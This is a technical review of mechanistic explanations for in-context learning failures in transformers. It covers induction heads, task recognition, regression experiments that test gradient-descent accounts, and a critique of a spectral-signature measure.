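# Why Transformers Fail at In-Context Learning: Mechanistic Explanations and Their Evidence

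## What is in-context learning, and what would explain a failure of it?

In-context learning (ICL) is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The term came into wide use with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Most large models built on the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all of today's language models, have this ability, but it is inconsistent. A model can pick up one labelling rule from a handful of examples and miss another that looks no harder. Researchers have proposed several explanations of what goes wrong inside the model in such cases. Comparing them requires an account of how a transformer gets from examples to an answer, and a standard for what counts as failure.

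Consider this prompt:

*otter → K; hammer → M; heron → K; spade →*

The three labelled words are demonstrations (worked input-output examples), and "spade" is the query. Someone who reads the rule as "animals get K, tools get M" will answer M. Ordinary text does not pair otters with K, so the model cannot recall the answer from pretraining, its initial training on a large body of text.

### From prompt to answer

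The model first cuts the text into tokens (assume one for each word, arrow and letter) and looks up a vector for each. From then on every token has its own running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, write the update for token $i$ at layer $l$ as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + \sum_{k} a_{i,k}^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

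Here $h_i^l$ is the hidden state of the token after that layer, $a_{i,k}^l$ is the output of attention head $k$, and $m_i^l$ is the output of a small network (an MLP) that works on one token at a time. Only the attention heads move information between tokens. A head assigns a weight to the current token and to each one before it, then takes the weighted sum of transformed copies of their hidden states. Any information about otters and hammers at the last arrow in the prompt therefore got there through attention.

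After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state of the last token by the unembedding, a matrix with one vector per vocabulary token, and gets one score (a logit) for each possible next token. Leaving aside a final normalisation step, the model prefers M to K exactly when

$$h \cdot (u_M - u_K) > 0$$

where $u_M$ and $u_K$ are the unembedding vectors of the two labels. Since $h$ is a sum, so is the left-hand side, and a researcher can work out how much each head added to it or took away.

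What happens between the first and last layers is harder to establish. Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, traced it on six sentence-classification datasets in four open models, Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Falcon (7 and 40 billion). In their account, applied to the prompt above, the hidden state at each arrow first comes to encode the word before it. In the 80-layer Llama 3 70B, this happens mostly in the first 28 layers. Attention heads then copy that encoding onto the label that follows, so the vector at the first K carries some information about both "otter" and "K". Finally, heads at the last arrow compare the encoding of "spade" with these combined vectors and copy label information from the ones most like it, which should be the M after "hammer". Disabling these steps badly damaged performance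 but did not eliminate it, and Cho and colleagues found other routes that run in parallel.

### The induction circuit

The copying steps in this account are an elaborate form of a circuit that researchers first described in small transformers. Suppose the text contains "A B ... A", where A and B can be any tokens. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token onto the token after it, so the vector at B contains information about A. In a later layer, an induction head at the second A compares the current token with this copied information, finds the match at B, and copies B forward, so the model outputs B. This works on nonsense as well as on English. The circuit needs two layers because the first head has to write the information before the second can read it.

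Applied literally, the rule gets the example wrong. The current token is an arrow, and the three earlier arrows in the prompt were followed by K, M and K. A head that matches on the arrow alone will raise K's score twice as much as M's. This narrows the answer to the right pair of labels, but choosing between them requires matching on what came before the arrow.

Yang and colleagues found a similar division in real models. They ranked all of a model's attention heads by how far each head's output lies in the space of the candidate labels, and separately by how far it favours the correct label over the others. The strongest 10% of induction heads averaged about the top 20% in the first ranking but only the top 50% in the second, the same as heads picked at random. In these models (mainly Llama 3 8B), induction heads seem to help identify the candidate labels but do little to help choose the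 correct one.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Consider a prompt of film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative". A model that has met thousands of reviews in pretraining hardly needs to know which review got which label. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call this task recognition: the inputs and the labels together identify a familiar task, and the model applies what it already has. In their notation, pure task recognition means

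$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

so that the pairing of inputs with labels makes no difference to the answer. Task learning is the ability to pick up a new mapping from the pairs themselves, as the otter prompt demands.

To separate the two abilities, Pan and colleagues tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification datasets under three conditions. The first used correct labels. The second drew the demonstration labels at random from the usual set, so the models could use only task recognition. The third replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols and removed all instructions, so the models could use only task learning.

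With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations, and neither larger models nor more demonstrations improved much on that. With arbitrary labels, small models did poorly however many demonstrations they got, while large models improved steeply as demonstrations were added. At 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate as they were with ordinary labels. Accuracy rose more slowly on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) than on sentiment classification.

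These models are old, and the sizes at which task learning appears may have changed since. The distinction has held up better than those thresholds, but it isn't perfectly sharp. Pan and colleagues concede that a model that succeeds with arbitrary labels may still be matching the demonstrations to some concept from pretraining. In the otter prompt, for example, the letters are new labels for a difference between animals and tools that the model already learned in pretraining.

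Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked the two abilities during pretraining. They found that the abilities compete, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

### Failing by what standard?

A model that answers K for "spade" has not necessarily failed. "Otter" and "heron" have five letters and "hammer" has six, so the rule "five letters get K, six get M" fits all three demonstrations. "Spade" has five letters, so K is correct under that rule.

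So a claim of failure needs a standard to compare the model against, and papers use at least four. In an invented example, a model answers 70 of 100 queries like this one correctly. The animal rule and the letter-count rule give the same answer on 60 of those queries, nothing in the prompts favours either rule, and each is equally likely to be the true one. A perfect reasoner would then expect to get 80 right, the 60 plus half of the other 40.

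| Yardstick | Its score | Verdict on the model's 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | Success |
| Best predictor available from the demonstrations | 80% | Failure, by ten points |
| A named algorithm: copy the label of the most similar demonstration | 70%, with nearly the same answers | The model does what this algorithm does, and the algorithm sets the limit |
| The same model with the rule stated outright | 71% | Almost no failure to learn the rule; the trouble lies in applying it |

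Chance is the easiest standard to beat, and it is too easy when the labels are familiar, because Pan and colleagues' models beat it even with randomly labeled demonstrations. The best available predictor is the fairest standard, but computing its answer requires knowing how likely each rule was before the demonstrations. Researchers set those probabilities in synthetic experiments, but nobody knows them for natural language, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from small models on artificial tasks. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) avoids this problem by using demonstrations that fit only one concept, so ambiguous evidence cannot explain a wrong answer.

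Correct answers also need careful interpretation. *Beyond Prediction* cites earlier work in which models often labelled new examples correctly without recovering the general rule. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) measures models against the accuracy of human participants, and likewise cautions that high accuracy alone does not show that a model induced the rule.

A model's in-context learning can be compared very precisely with a named algorithm. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained a 12-layer transformer on regression problems with 16 input dimensions. Only four dimensions mattered in any one prompt, and one of four possible hidden patterns determined which. Without noise, a learner that identifies the pattern can bring its error close to zero after four examples, while one that doesn't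 may need 16. The error curve therefore shows which method the model resembles. Early in training, the curve resembled that of 16-dimensional regression, and by the end it had reached that of four-dimensional regression. The early model was learning from its context, but it failed by the stricter standard of performing as well as a learner that identifies the pattern.

*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested current AI agents on 160 tasks on computers and simulated robots, each under an arbitrary rule that the agent received as text, as a video demonstration, or not at all. Without the rule, agents succeeded at most 8% of the time. On the computer tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 81.8% of the time whether it read the rule or watched the demonstration, so by this comparison it shows no deficit in learning from demonstrations. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded 23.6% of the time when it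 read the rule and 14.5% when it watched the demonstration. GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of the questions about the robot rules correctly but completed only 20% of those tasks, so its failures there plainly had little to do with identifying the rule. These agents work through many steps and can look at the demonstration as often as they need, so the figures don't measure what happens in a single pass through a model. They do show that a raw success rate can be badly misleading about the source of an error.

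### Where the error can arise

If the animal rule is correct and the model answered K, at least four things could have happened inside the model.

The information may never have formed, so that nothing in the hidden state at the last arrow distinguishes a tool from an animal, or connects tools with M. It may have formed weakly, as a component so small that minor variation in the rest of the vector obscures it. It may have formed well enough for an outside observer to detect it in the hidden state, but no later layer uses it to raise the score for M. A model can, for example, separate two classes along a direction that has little effect on the output of its unembedding. Or the information may have raised the score for M as it should, but something else raised the score for K by more.

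Even this short prompt contains several candidates for that "something else". K is both the more frequent label and the most recent one, and models tend to rely more on later demonstrations. Cho and colleagues trace this bias to the similarity between hidden states at nearby positions. Labels also have prior associations. Pan and colleagues found that even the digit "0" tends to be associated with "negative", so they randomly reassigned the labels for every prompt.

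From the outside all four cases look identical, and they can occur together, since a weak signal is easier to override. Some algebra helps to keep them apart. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, compare two prompts that differ only in the content of the rule. Let $\Delta B_{\ell,i}$ be the resulting difference in what attention carries from the rule's tokens to position $i$ at layer $\ell$, and let $g_{\ell,i}$ be the gradient of the log-probability of a given next token with respect to that contribution. The change in the log-probability is then approximately

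$$\delta \approx \sum_{\ell,i} \lVert g_{\ell,i} \rVert \, \lVert \Delta B_{\ell,i} \rVert \cos\theta_{\ell,i}$$

where $\theta_{\ell,i}$ is the angle between the two vectors. If $\Delta B$ is tiny, little information about the rule arrives by this route. If $\Delta B$ is large but nearly at right angles to the gradient, the information arrives and the output barely responds. Terms with opposite signs can cancel. And a healthy positive total can still lose to a competing token that started far enough ahead. The formula is a first-order approximation, whose error grows with the square of $\Delta B$, and it leaves out whatever the rule does by other paths, so it is better for sorting the possibilities than for exact accounting.

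### What a mechanistic explanation owes

A mechanistic explanation must identify a component or direction inside the model, predict what will happen in an untested case, and support this with an intervention that changes the outcome. It is useful to know that some property of the hidden states is strong on tasks where a model does well and weak where it does badly, but this correlation is not enough, because easy tasks might produce both the property and the good scores.

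Some of the tools for this work only read the model's internal states. For example, researchers train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier, to predict a property such as "tool or animal" from hidden states, then test it on examples it has not seen. High accuracy means that the property is decodable from the hidden states, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that property.

The logit lens applies the model's own unembedding to a hidden state from an earlier layer. In the otter prompt, this would show the layer, if any, at which M overtakes K. The lens can miss information in a direction that the unembedding does not read, even if later layers would have converted it into one that it does read.

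To find singular vectors, researchers stack many hidden states into a matrix and identify the perpendicular directions that account for most of its total squared size, in descending order. Chen and colleagues applied a related method, principal component analysis, to the changes that a rule makes to hidden states. Ten directions captured far more of those changes than the about 0.2% that ten random directions would capture. But a direction can account for much of the change without determining the model's answer, so researchers have to intervene on the model to test whether it does.

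Ablation removes a component or a direction and checks whether behaviour depends on it. Yang and colleagues did this to the heads they had ranked, in a test that comes close to meeting all three demands. They predicted that removing the heads for label recognition would lower both accuracy and the share of answers that were among the prompt's labels, and that removing the heads that favour the correct label would lower accuracy but leave that share largely intact, so that the model would be close to guessing among the labels. In Llama 3 8B, averaged over seven datasets, removing the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top 3% of the correct-label heads lowered accuracy by about 30% and the share of valid labels by only about 10%. Then they scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, which leaves no mapping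 to learn, and removing the correct-label heads made almost no difference, as it should on their account. ("Recognition" here means recognising the set of labels, which is narrower than what Pan and colleagues mean by it.)

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. Han and colleagues replaced the layer-5 activations in their regression model with the average for one of the four hidden patterns. The error fell when the average came from the prompt's own pattern and rose sharply when it came from another. The layer-5 state therefore influences the choice of method rather than only correlating with it, at least in that small transformer.

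Steering adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs. Researchers call the vector a task vector if it comes from the model's activations on demonstrations and makes the model do the task without them. Chen and colleagues took the difference that a rule makes to the hidden states and injected it into runs on a prompt with a different rule. This restored the original behaviour in 98% of cases on average across a Qwen, a Mistral and a Llama model, compared with 8% for a control vector without rule content and 15% for a vector from a mismatched rule. The result is strong evidence that the vector carries the rule in a form that later layers can use. It is weaker evidence about failures, because a vector can be enough to produce a behaviour without being what was missing when the model failed to produce it on its own.

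### Single-pass learning and current models

The best transformers now do well at learning from examples, so it may seem odd to ask why they fail at it. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule and the solver must apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a top score of 24% in the 2025 competition. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, lists 92.5% in its results table for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July 2026 (one entry for its Sol, Terra and Luna versions) and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November. The competition figure is not directly comparable, because entrants had a tight computing budget, but the later scores show that current systems can infer rules from a few examples.

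These scores measure something other than in-context learning in a single pass. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* separates base models, which answer in one shot, from reasoning systems, whose scores change with how much they reason before answering. A reasoning system can write down a hypothesis, check it against the examples, discard it and try another, and everything it writes becomes context for the next step. On the newer ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, GPT-6 Astra recorded game mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A model that cannot infer the right label from three demonstrations in a single pass may well do so over a thousand written steps, and its final score would not show that it had failed in a single pass.

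The same gap also limits inference from smaller models to larger ones. Most of the mechanistic evidence comes from small transformers on synthetic tasks and from open models of up to about 70 billion parameters, usually answering with a single token. The reasons a 12-layer network trained on regression fails may or may not apply to a larger model with a different training history. To find out, researchers need to look for the same component in the larger model and intervene on it.

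## Do transformers fail because they never learned the general algorithm?

Perhaps the simplest explanation for a failure is that the model never learned a general method of learning from examples, only a procedure that works on prompts like those in its training data. The opposing view is that a trained transformer has a standard statistical algorithm in its weights and runs it on any demonstrations in the prompt. Researchers have tested these views mainly on linear regression, where they can calculate the answer a perfect learner would give.

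Each demonstration in these experiments has an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, and an output $y = w \cdot x$. The weight vector $w$ is the task. It changes from prompt to prompt, and the model has to infer it. Ordinary least squares, the textbook method, chooses the $w$ with the smallest total squared error on the demonstrations. Without noise, it recovers $w$ exactly from $d$ demonstrations whose inputs are linearly independent.

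### Regression in a single forward pass

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters on such prompts, with $d = 20$. Squared error was scaled so that always answering zero would score 1. As the number of demonstrations grew, the transformer's error on new tasks fell about as fast as the error of least squares. With 20 demonstrations, least squares reached zero error and the transformer reached 0.02. The transformer's error fell to 0.0006 with 40 demonstrations.

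Memorising the training tasks could not explain this, because even the best of the 32 million weight vectors used in training would have given an error of about 0.2. The model also did reasonably well when the test prompts had noisy outputs, or when the query came from a different region of the input space than the demonstrations. Garg and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to perform linear regression "with some generality".

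They did not establish which algorithm it was using. Gradient descent became the leading candidate. It starts from a guess for $w$ and repeatedly moves that guess in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) recount in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* that Ekin Akyürek's and Johannes von Oswald's groups showed by construction that attention layers can carry out such steps. Von Oswald's group also observed a variant of gradient descent in trained models.

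The construction is short. It leaves out the softmax, the function that normally turns attention scores into positive weights adding up to one. Each demonstration is a single token containing $x_i$ and $y_i$, and the query token contains $x_q$ and a zero. The attention head scores demonstration $i$ by $x_i^\top A x_q$, where $A$ is a symmetric matrix fixed by the model's weights, and copies $y_i$ in proportion to that score. With $n$ demonstrations, the layer's prediction (up to a sign convention) is

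$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \, x_i^\top A \, x_q$$

Now take the squared error that gradient descent would try to reduce, $R(w) = \frac{1}{2n} \sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$. At $w = 0$ its gradient is $-\frac{1}{n} \sum_i y_i x_i$. One step from zero, with the gradient multiplied by $A$, gives

$$w_1 = 0 - A \nabla R(0) = \frac{1}{n} A \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

and $w_1 \cdot x_q$ is exactly $\hat{y}$. So the attention layer makes the same prediction as one gradient step. If $A$ is a number times the identity matrix, this is plain gradient descent, and the number is the step size. Any other $A$ makes the step longer in some directions than in others. This is preconditioned gradient descent, and $A$ is the preconditioner. A stack of $L$ such layers takes $L$ steps.

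Ahn and colleagues also worked out which $A$ is best. Suppose that the inputs are Gaussian with variance $\lambda_j$ along direction $j$, and that the tasks come from a standard Gaussian. For a single layer, the training loss is then lowest when $A$ multiplies direction $j$ by

$$a_j = \frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n} \lambda_j + \frac{1}{n} \sum_k \lambda_k}$$

With many demonstrations this is close to $1/\lambda_j$, which evens out the differences in variance. The results for deeper networks are weaker, showing only that certain stationary points of the loss correspond to preconditioned steps, though experiments with three layers agreed with them. The important point for explaining failures is that $A$ depends on the training distribution and does not change with the prompt.

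In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) extend this account to softmax attention. They trained one-layer models on a synthetic classification task and found that softmax attention also behaves like a gradient step. The step gives more weight to demonstrations near the query and shrinks when many demonstrations are close to it.

### Training on half of the space

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, tested generality more strictly. They trained the same 12-layer design with 20-dimensional inputs and 40 demonstrations per prompt, drawing the tasks from all 20 dimensions but every training input from a randomly chosen 10-dimensional subspace. They then tested the model on inputs from that subspace, from its orthogonal complement (the 10 dimensions at right angles to it), and from the full space.

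For example, suppose that in two dimensions all training inputs lie on the horizontal axis and the task in the test prompt is $w = (2, 3)$.

| Test inputs | Demonstrations | Query | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training subspace | (1, 0) → 2; (2, 0) → 4 | (3, 0) | 6 |
| Orthogonal complement | (0, 1) → 3; (0, 2) → 6 | (0, 3) | 9 |
| Full space | (1, 1) → 5; (2, −1) → 1 | (1, 2) | 8 |

Least squares gets all three right. Suppose a learner instead discards the vertical coordinate and runs least squares on the rest. On the orthogonal prompt, every input becomes zero, so it outputs zero. On the full-space prompt, it is left with 1 → 5 and 2 → 1. The best slope is $(1 \cdot 5 + 2 \cdot 1)/(1 + 4) = 1.4$, so it predicts 1.4 instead of 8. It also gets the horizontal weight wrong (1.4 instead of 2), because the outputs still include the contribution of the discarded coordinate.

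Hill and colleagues used this learner, which they call least squares on projected inputs, as a control. Their transformer did well on inputs from the training subspace and much worse on inputs from its orthogonal complement. When they blended the two kinds of input, its error rose gradually with the share of the orthogonal component. Its errors also differed from the control's, so it was not simply running least squares on only the familiar directions.

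They got nearly the same pattern when they restricted the tasks, instead of the inputs, to a subspace. They also multiplied the inputs by factors from 0.5 to 10. This made almost no difference to least squares, but the error of a transformer trained at a single scale grew rapidly as the factor moved away from 1. Training on three scales made this much less severe.

Hill and colleagues conclude from these results that least squares, gradient descent and similar rules cannot explain how transformers generalise in context. This appears to conflict with the robustness Garg and colleagues reported. Hill and colleagues suggest that the earlier test succeeded because its shift occurred within the prompt, but Garg and colleagues also tested shifts between training and test prompts. The transformers more likely succeeded because Garg and colleagues' training inputs covered all 20 dimensions, so neither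 the noisy outputs nor the displaced queries involved a direction that was absent from training.

### What failure outside the subspace rules out

The experiment does rule out every method that treats all directions alike. (The arguments and calculations in this part are original and do not come from Hill and colleagues' paper.) Least squares is one such method, because rotating every input in a prompt leaves its answer unchanged. So are gradient descent with a single step size and ridge regression, a variant of least squares that penalises large weights. Because the tasks come evenly from all directions, a rotation that carries the training subspace onto its complement turns training prompts into orthogonal prompts of exactly equal difficulty. Any method that treats all directions alike must therefore have the same average error on both. The transformer did not, so its method must treat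 some directions differently from others.

Preconditioned gradient descent is such a method. In the two-dimensional example, one linear-attention layer can have a preconditioner that multiplies the horizontal direction by $a_1$ and the vertical by $a_2$. On the first prompt in the table, the layer predicts $15 a_1$, which is correct if $a_1 = 0.4$. On the orthogonal prompt it predicts $22.5 a_2$, which would be correct if $a_2$ were also 0.4. But $a_2$ has no effect on predictions for training inputs on the horizontal axis, so it keeps its initial value. If that value is 0, the layer predicts 0 instead of 9, and if it is 1, the layer predicts 22.5.

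The same thing happens in 20 dimensions. With 40 demonstrations, Ahn and colleagues' formula gives a multiplier of about 0.78 inside the training subspace and 4 outside it. The outside value is arbitrary because it never affects the training loss. This one-layer learner's expected squared error is about 2.2 inside the subspace. Outside it, the error is about 134 if the multiplier is 4, and 10 if the multiplier is zero, which is no better than always answering zero.

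The gradient descent explanation also predicts the failures on scaled-up inputs. Doubling the inputs quadruples the effective size of each step, so a step size that suited the training data overshoots.

A single linear layer is a poor model of Hill and colleagues' network, which has 12 softmax layers and MLPs and is far more accurate in its training subspace. But it shows that a model can run gradient descent and still fail in every way they report if it learned its preconditioner from restricted data. Their gradient-descent baseline used one learning rate for all directions, and the projected control covers only a learner that gives the new directions no weight, so neither comparison rules this out.

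The rotation argument also implies that the network can do regression with ten unknowns. If an orthogonal prompt is rotated back into the training subspace before the model receives it, it becomes an ordinary training prompt, which the model solves as well as any other. But the model cannot apply this ability to inputs in other directions. One possible source of the failure is the first operation, a learned linear map from the 20 input coordinates to the model's 256, because training on one subspace does little to determine how that map should treat the other directions.

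Hill and colleagues restricted the tasks instead, and in this case failure is arguably what a good learner should produce. If $w$ always lies in a known 10-dimensional subspace, ten demonstrations are enough to find it, whereas least squares needs 20. The researchers trained models on task subspaces of 5, 10 and 15 dimensions, and each model's error levelled off after about as many demonstrations as its subspace had dimensions, so the models evidently used the restriction. An ideal Bayesian learner with the same training would too, and it would fail on tasks outside the subspace because it would have ruled them out.

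Whether any of this counts as "gradient descent" depends on the definition. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) uses a strict one, under which a linear transformer implements gradient descent only if a single step size reproduces its updates on every dataset. A preconditioner fitted to one subspace doesn't meet that definition. In the same paper, a linear transformer estimated $w$ over several rounds, with each round's output fed into the next. Training with more rounds brought the model closer to a generic gradient-descent solver and lowered its out-of-distribution error, even though its in-distribution loss was already zero. Zero loss on the training distribution therefore doesn't show that a model has learned the general algorithm.

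Bordelon et al. (2026) found in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* that extra layers help a great deal when the covariance of the inputs changes from prompt to prompt. When the covariance stays fixed, extra layers help only if the context is limited. This fits the preconditioner account, since a model can store a fixed correction in its weights but has to compute one that changes with each prompt.

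### The gap inside the training distribution

Hill and colleagues also found that even without a shift, in the training subspace, the error of least squares was several orders of magnitude lower than the transformer's once a prompt had more demonstrations than unknowns. They take this as clear evidence that transformers do not emulate least squares.

Garg and colleagues had already seen such a gap (0.0006 against zero) and called the performance comparable. Both descriptions are defensible. The outputs contain no noise, so an exact solver's error is zero up to rounding, and any approximate method's error will be orders of magnitude larger. Ridge regression also did worse than the exact solver in Hill and colleagues' comparison. The gap is good evidence against an exact solver, but much weaker evidence against methods that approach the solution step by step.

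A rough calculation, also original to this report, supports this. It assumes 40 random demonstrations in 20 dimensions and uses the large-dimension approximation for how unevenly such inputs spread. Twelve gradient steps with one well-chosen step size leave an error of around 0.01 on Garg and colleagues' scale, while twelve steps with optimally varied sizes leave about 0.0001. They measured 0.0006, which lies between the two. The comparison is loose, partly because their inputs and outputs arrive as separate tokens, so some layers have to combine them before any gradient step can start. Still, the size of the gap is no reason to reject an iterative method.

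Transformers may fail partly because their arithmetic is imprecise. Liu, Grogan and colleagues found in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?* that the mean squared error of transformers levels off at about $10^{-5}$ even when the demonstrations fully determine the answer. That is nine orders of magnitude worse than simple algorithms such as gradient descent. When they trained transformers on basic operations, the models struggled to learn even element-by-element vector multiplication precisely. A network could have the right sequence of steps and still carry out each one inexactly.

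Reading the algorithm from the weights would settle the question, but this has proved difficult even with a single input variable. A gradient step needs only products, which attention computes naturally, but the least-squares formula also needs a division. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives a construction that outputs the least-squares estimate, in which layer normalisation (the rescaling of hidden states between layers) can do the division. In one training run, the network may not have used layer normalisation this way, which suggests that different runs can find different solvers. The same paper calls the experimental evidence for gradient descent "still unclear". A later paper, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), found its own construction mainly in a network trained with a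 penalty that pushes weights towards zero, and even there the construction did not fully explain the trained network.

### The spectral signature

Hill and colleagues looked for a pattern in the hidden states that would separate prompts the model can handle from those it can't, rather than trying to decode the weights.

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the hidden state at each of its 41 inputs (40 demonstrations and the query), immediately before the readout, a single vector $f$ that converts a hidden state into a number. Stack these as the rows of a matrix $Z_p$, with 41 rows and 256 columns.
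2. Compute the singular value decomposition $Z_p = U_p \Sigma_p V_p^\top$. The columns of $V_p$ are the singular vectors, ranked by size (their singular values).
3. Pool the hidden states of 20 prompts from one distribution and decompose them in the same way. The resulting directions, $V^*$, are the "canonical" ones for that distribution.
4. Compare each of the prompt's directions with the canonical direction of the same rank:

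$$C_p = \operatorname{diag}(V^{*\top} V_p)$$

The first entry of $C_p$ is the cosine of the angle between the two leading directions, the second is the cosine for the second pair, and so on.

5. Fit a two-dimensional Gaussian, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $S$, to the first two entries for a sample of prompts from the training subspace. A held-out prompt with entries $c$ falls inside the 95% region if

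$$(c - \mu)^\top S^{-1} (c - \mu) \le 5.99$$

In the model trained on the restricted inputs, the first two singular values were much larger than the rest for prompts from the training subspace, and the first two directions were almost identical from prompt to prompt. Hill and colleagues call this stable pair a spectral signature. Prompts from the orthogonal complement had larger and flatter singular values, and their leading directions varied. The region test, which measures every prompt against the canonical directions of the training subspace, gave these averages over 20 repetitions:

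| Model trained on | Training-subspace prompts inside the region | Orthogonal prompts inside the region |
|---|---|---|
| The 10-dimensional subspace | 94.45% | 19.39% |
| The full space | 91.48% | 92.9% |

The figures for training-subspace prompts are expected, since a 95% region should contain about 95% of the data it was fitted to. The contrast between 19.39% and 92.9% is more informative because it shows that orthogonal prompts follow the signature when the model was trained on similar inputs. The signature therefore reflects the model's training, not some peculiarity of the prompts. It is useful for detecting unfamiliar prompts, but it fails to flag nearly one in five orthogonal prompts.

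Hill and colleagues then tested whether the signature is related to the model's accuracy by correlating the sum of the first two squared cosines with the model's average loss on each prompt. The correlation was −0.557, or about 31% of the variance in loss. But they pooled prompts from the training subspace, where loss is low and the signature strong, with prompts from the orthogonal complement, where loss is high and the signature weak. Pooling two such groups produces a correlation even if the signature predicts nothing within either group.

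Their test of the readout examines the mechanism more directly. They projected the hidden states onto the two canonical directions and discarded the rest. The projection kept about 98.5% of the size of the hidden states in the restricted model and 97% in the full-space model, and it changed the predictions by a mean squared difference of 0.195 and 0.09 respectively. Those changes are small compared with the output variances of 10 and 20, but large compared with the model's errors. Garg and colleagues' error of 0.0006 at 40 demonstrations is only 0.012 before scaling. The two directions seem to contain most of the answer, but much of the final accuracy seems to depend on what the projection discards.

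They also measured how much of the readout vector $f$ lies along each prompt's leading directions. For training-subspace prompts, the first two directions contained 89.7% of $f$'s squared length and the next eight less than 1%. For orthogonal prompts, the shares were 35.2% and 38.8%. So on orthogonal prompts, the readout lines up much less closely with the directions in which the hidden states are largest.

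### What the signature can miss

The full-space model has the signature on all kinds of prompts, but its error is still orders of magnitude higher than that of least squares. We therefore cannot use the signature to distinguish an exact solver from an approximate one.

The measure may not be specific to any algorithm. (The rest of this analysis of it is also original to this report.) Suppose that every final hidden state were a constant vector plus the model's prediction times a fixed direction. The matrix $Z_p$ would then have only two non-zero singular values, and the corresponding singular vectors would span the same plane in every prompt, whatever method had produced the predictions. This would be true even of a network that computed least squares perfectly. Hill and colleagues do not identify what their two directions encode, but they stack the raw hidden states without subtracting the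 mean, so one direction could well encode a constant.

The cosines themselves are also unreliable when two singular values are nearly equal. Singular vectors are ordered by singular value, so a tiny change can reverse their order. Suppose the canonical singular values are 10.0 along direction $a$ and 9.9 along direction $b$, and another prompt has 9.9 along $a$ and 10.0 along $b$. The two sets of hidden states are almost the same, but the formula compares $a$ with $b$ and $b$ with $a$. These directions are perpendicular, so both cosines are zero.

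Principal angles avoid this. They compare the planes that the two pairs span, and their cosines are the singular values of the $2 \times 2$ matrix $V^{*\top}_{1:2} V_{p,1:2}$. For the swapped pair, that matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both of its singular values are 1, so both angles are zero and the planes coincide. Other changes to the leading pair give the following results:

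| Change to the leading pair | Index-wise cosines | Sum of squares | Principal angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 2 | 0°, 0° |
| One vector reverses its sign | −1, 1 | 2 | 0°, 0° |
| The two vectors swap places | 0, 0 | 0 | 0°, 0° |
| Both rotate by 45° within their plane | 0.71, 0.71 | 1 | 0°, 0° |
| A new direction replaces one vector | 1, 0 | 1 | 0°, 90° |
| New directions replace both | 0, 0 | 0 | 90°, 90° |

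When two singular vectors harmlessly swap order, the cosines are the same as when the plane they span changes completely. Sign matters too, because a singular vector is defined only up to its sign and software can return either one. Hill and colleagues' formula takes signed cosines rank by rank, and they don't mention matching signs or order. For the correlation with loss they squared the cosines, which removes the sign problem but not the ordering problem. The region test has both problems.

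Neither problem seems to have affected the training-subspace prompts much, since their leading vectors were almost identical. Orthogonal prompts are more exposed because their singular values are flatter, and their cosines were also low. Reordering alone could account for some of the 81% of orthogonal prompts that fell outside the region, but it is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The share of the readout vector within the leading plane does not depend on the order, sign or rotation of the pair, yet it fell from 89.7% to 35.2%, so the plane itself must have changed. Recomputing the region test with principal angles would show how much of the 81% remains.

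Even a corrected measure would describe a symptom rather than a cause. Hill and colleagues record the hidden states at the last possible point, after the failure has already happened, and they do not test whether restoring the signature in a failing prompt reduces the error. That test would be awkward at that depth because the component along the readout vector is practically the answer. To find a cause, they would have to look in earlier layers, and they say they have not yet worked out how the signature interacts with attention heads, MLPs and layer normalisation.

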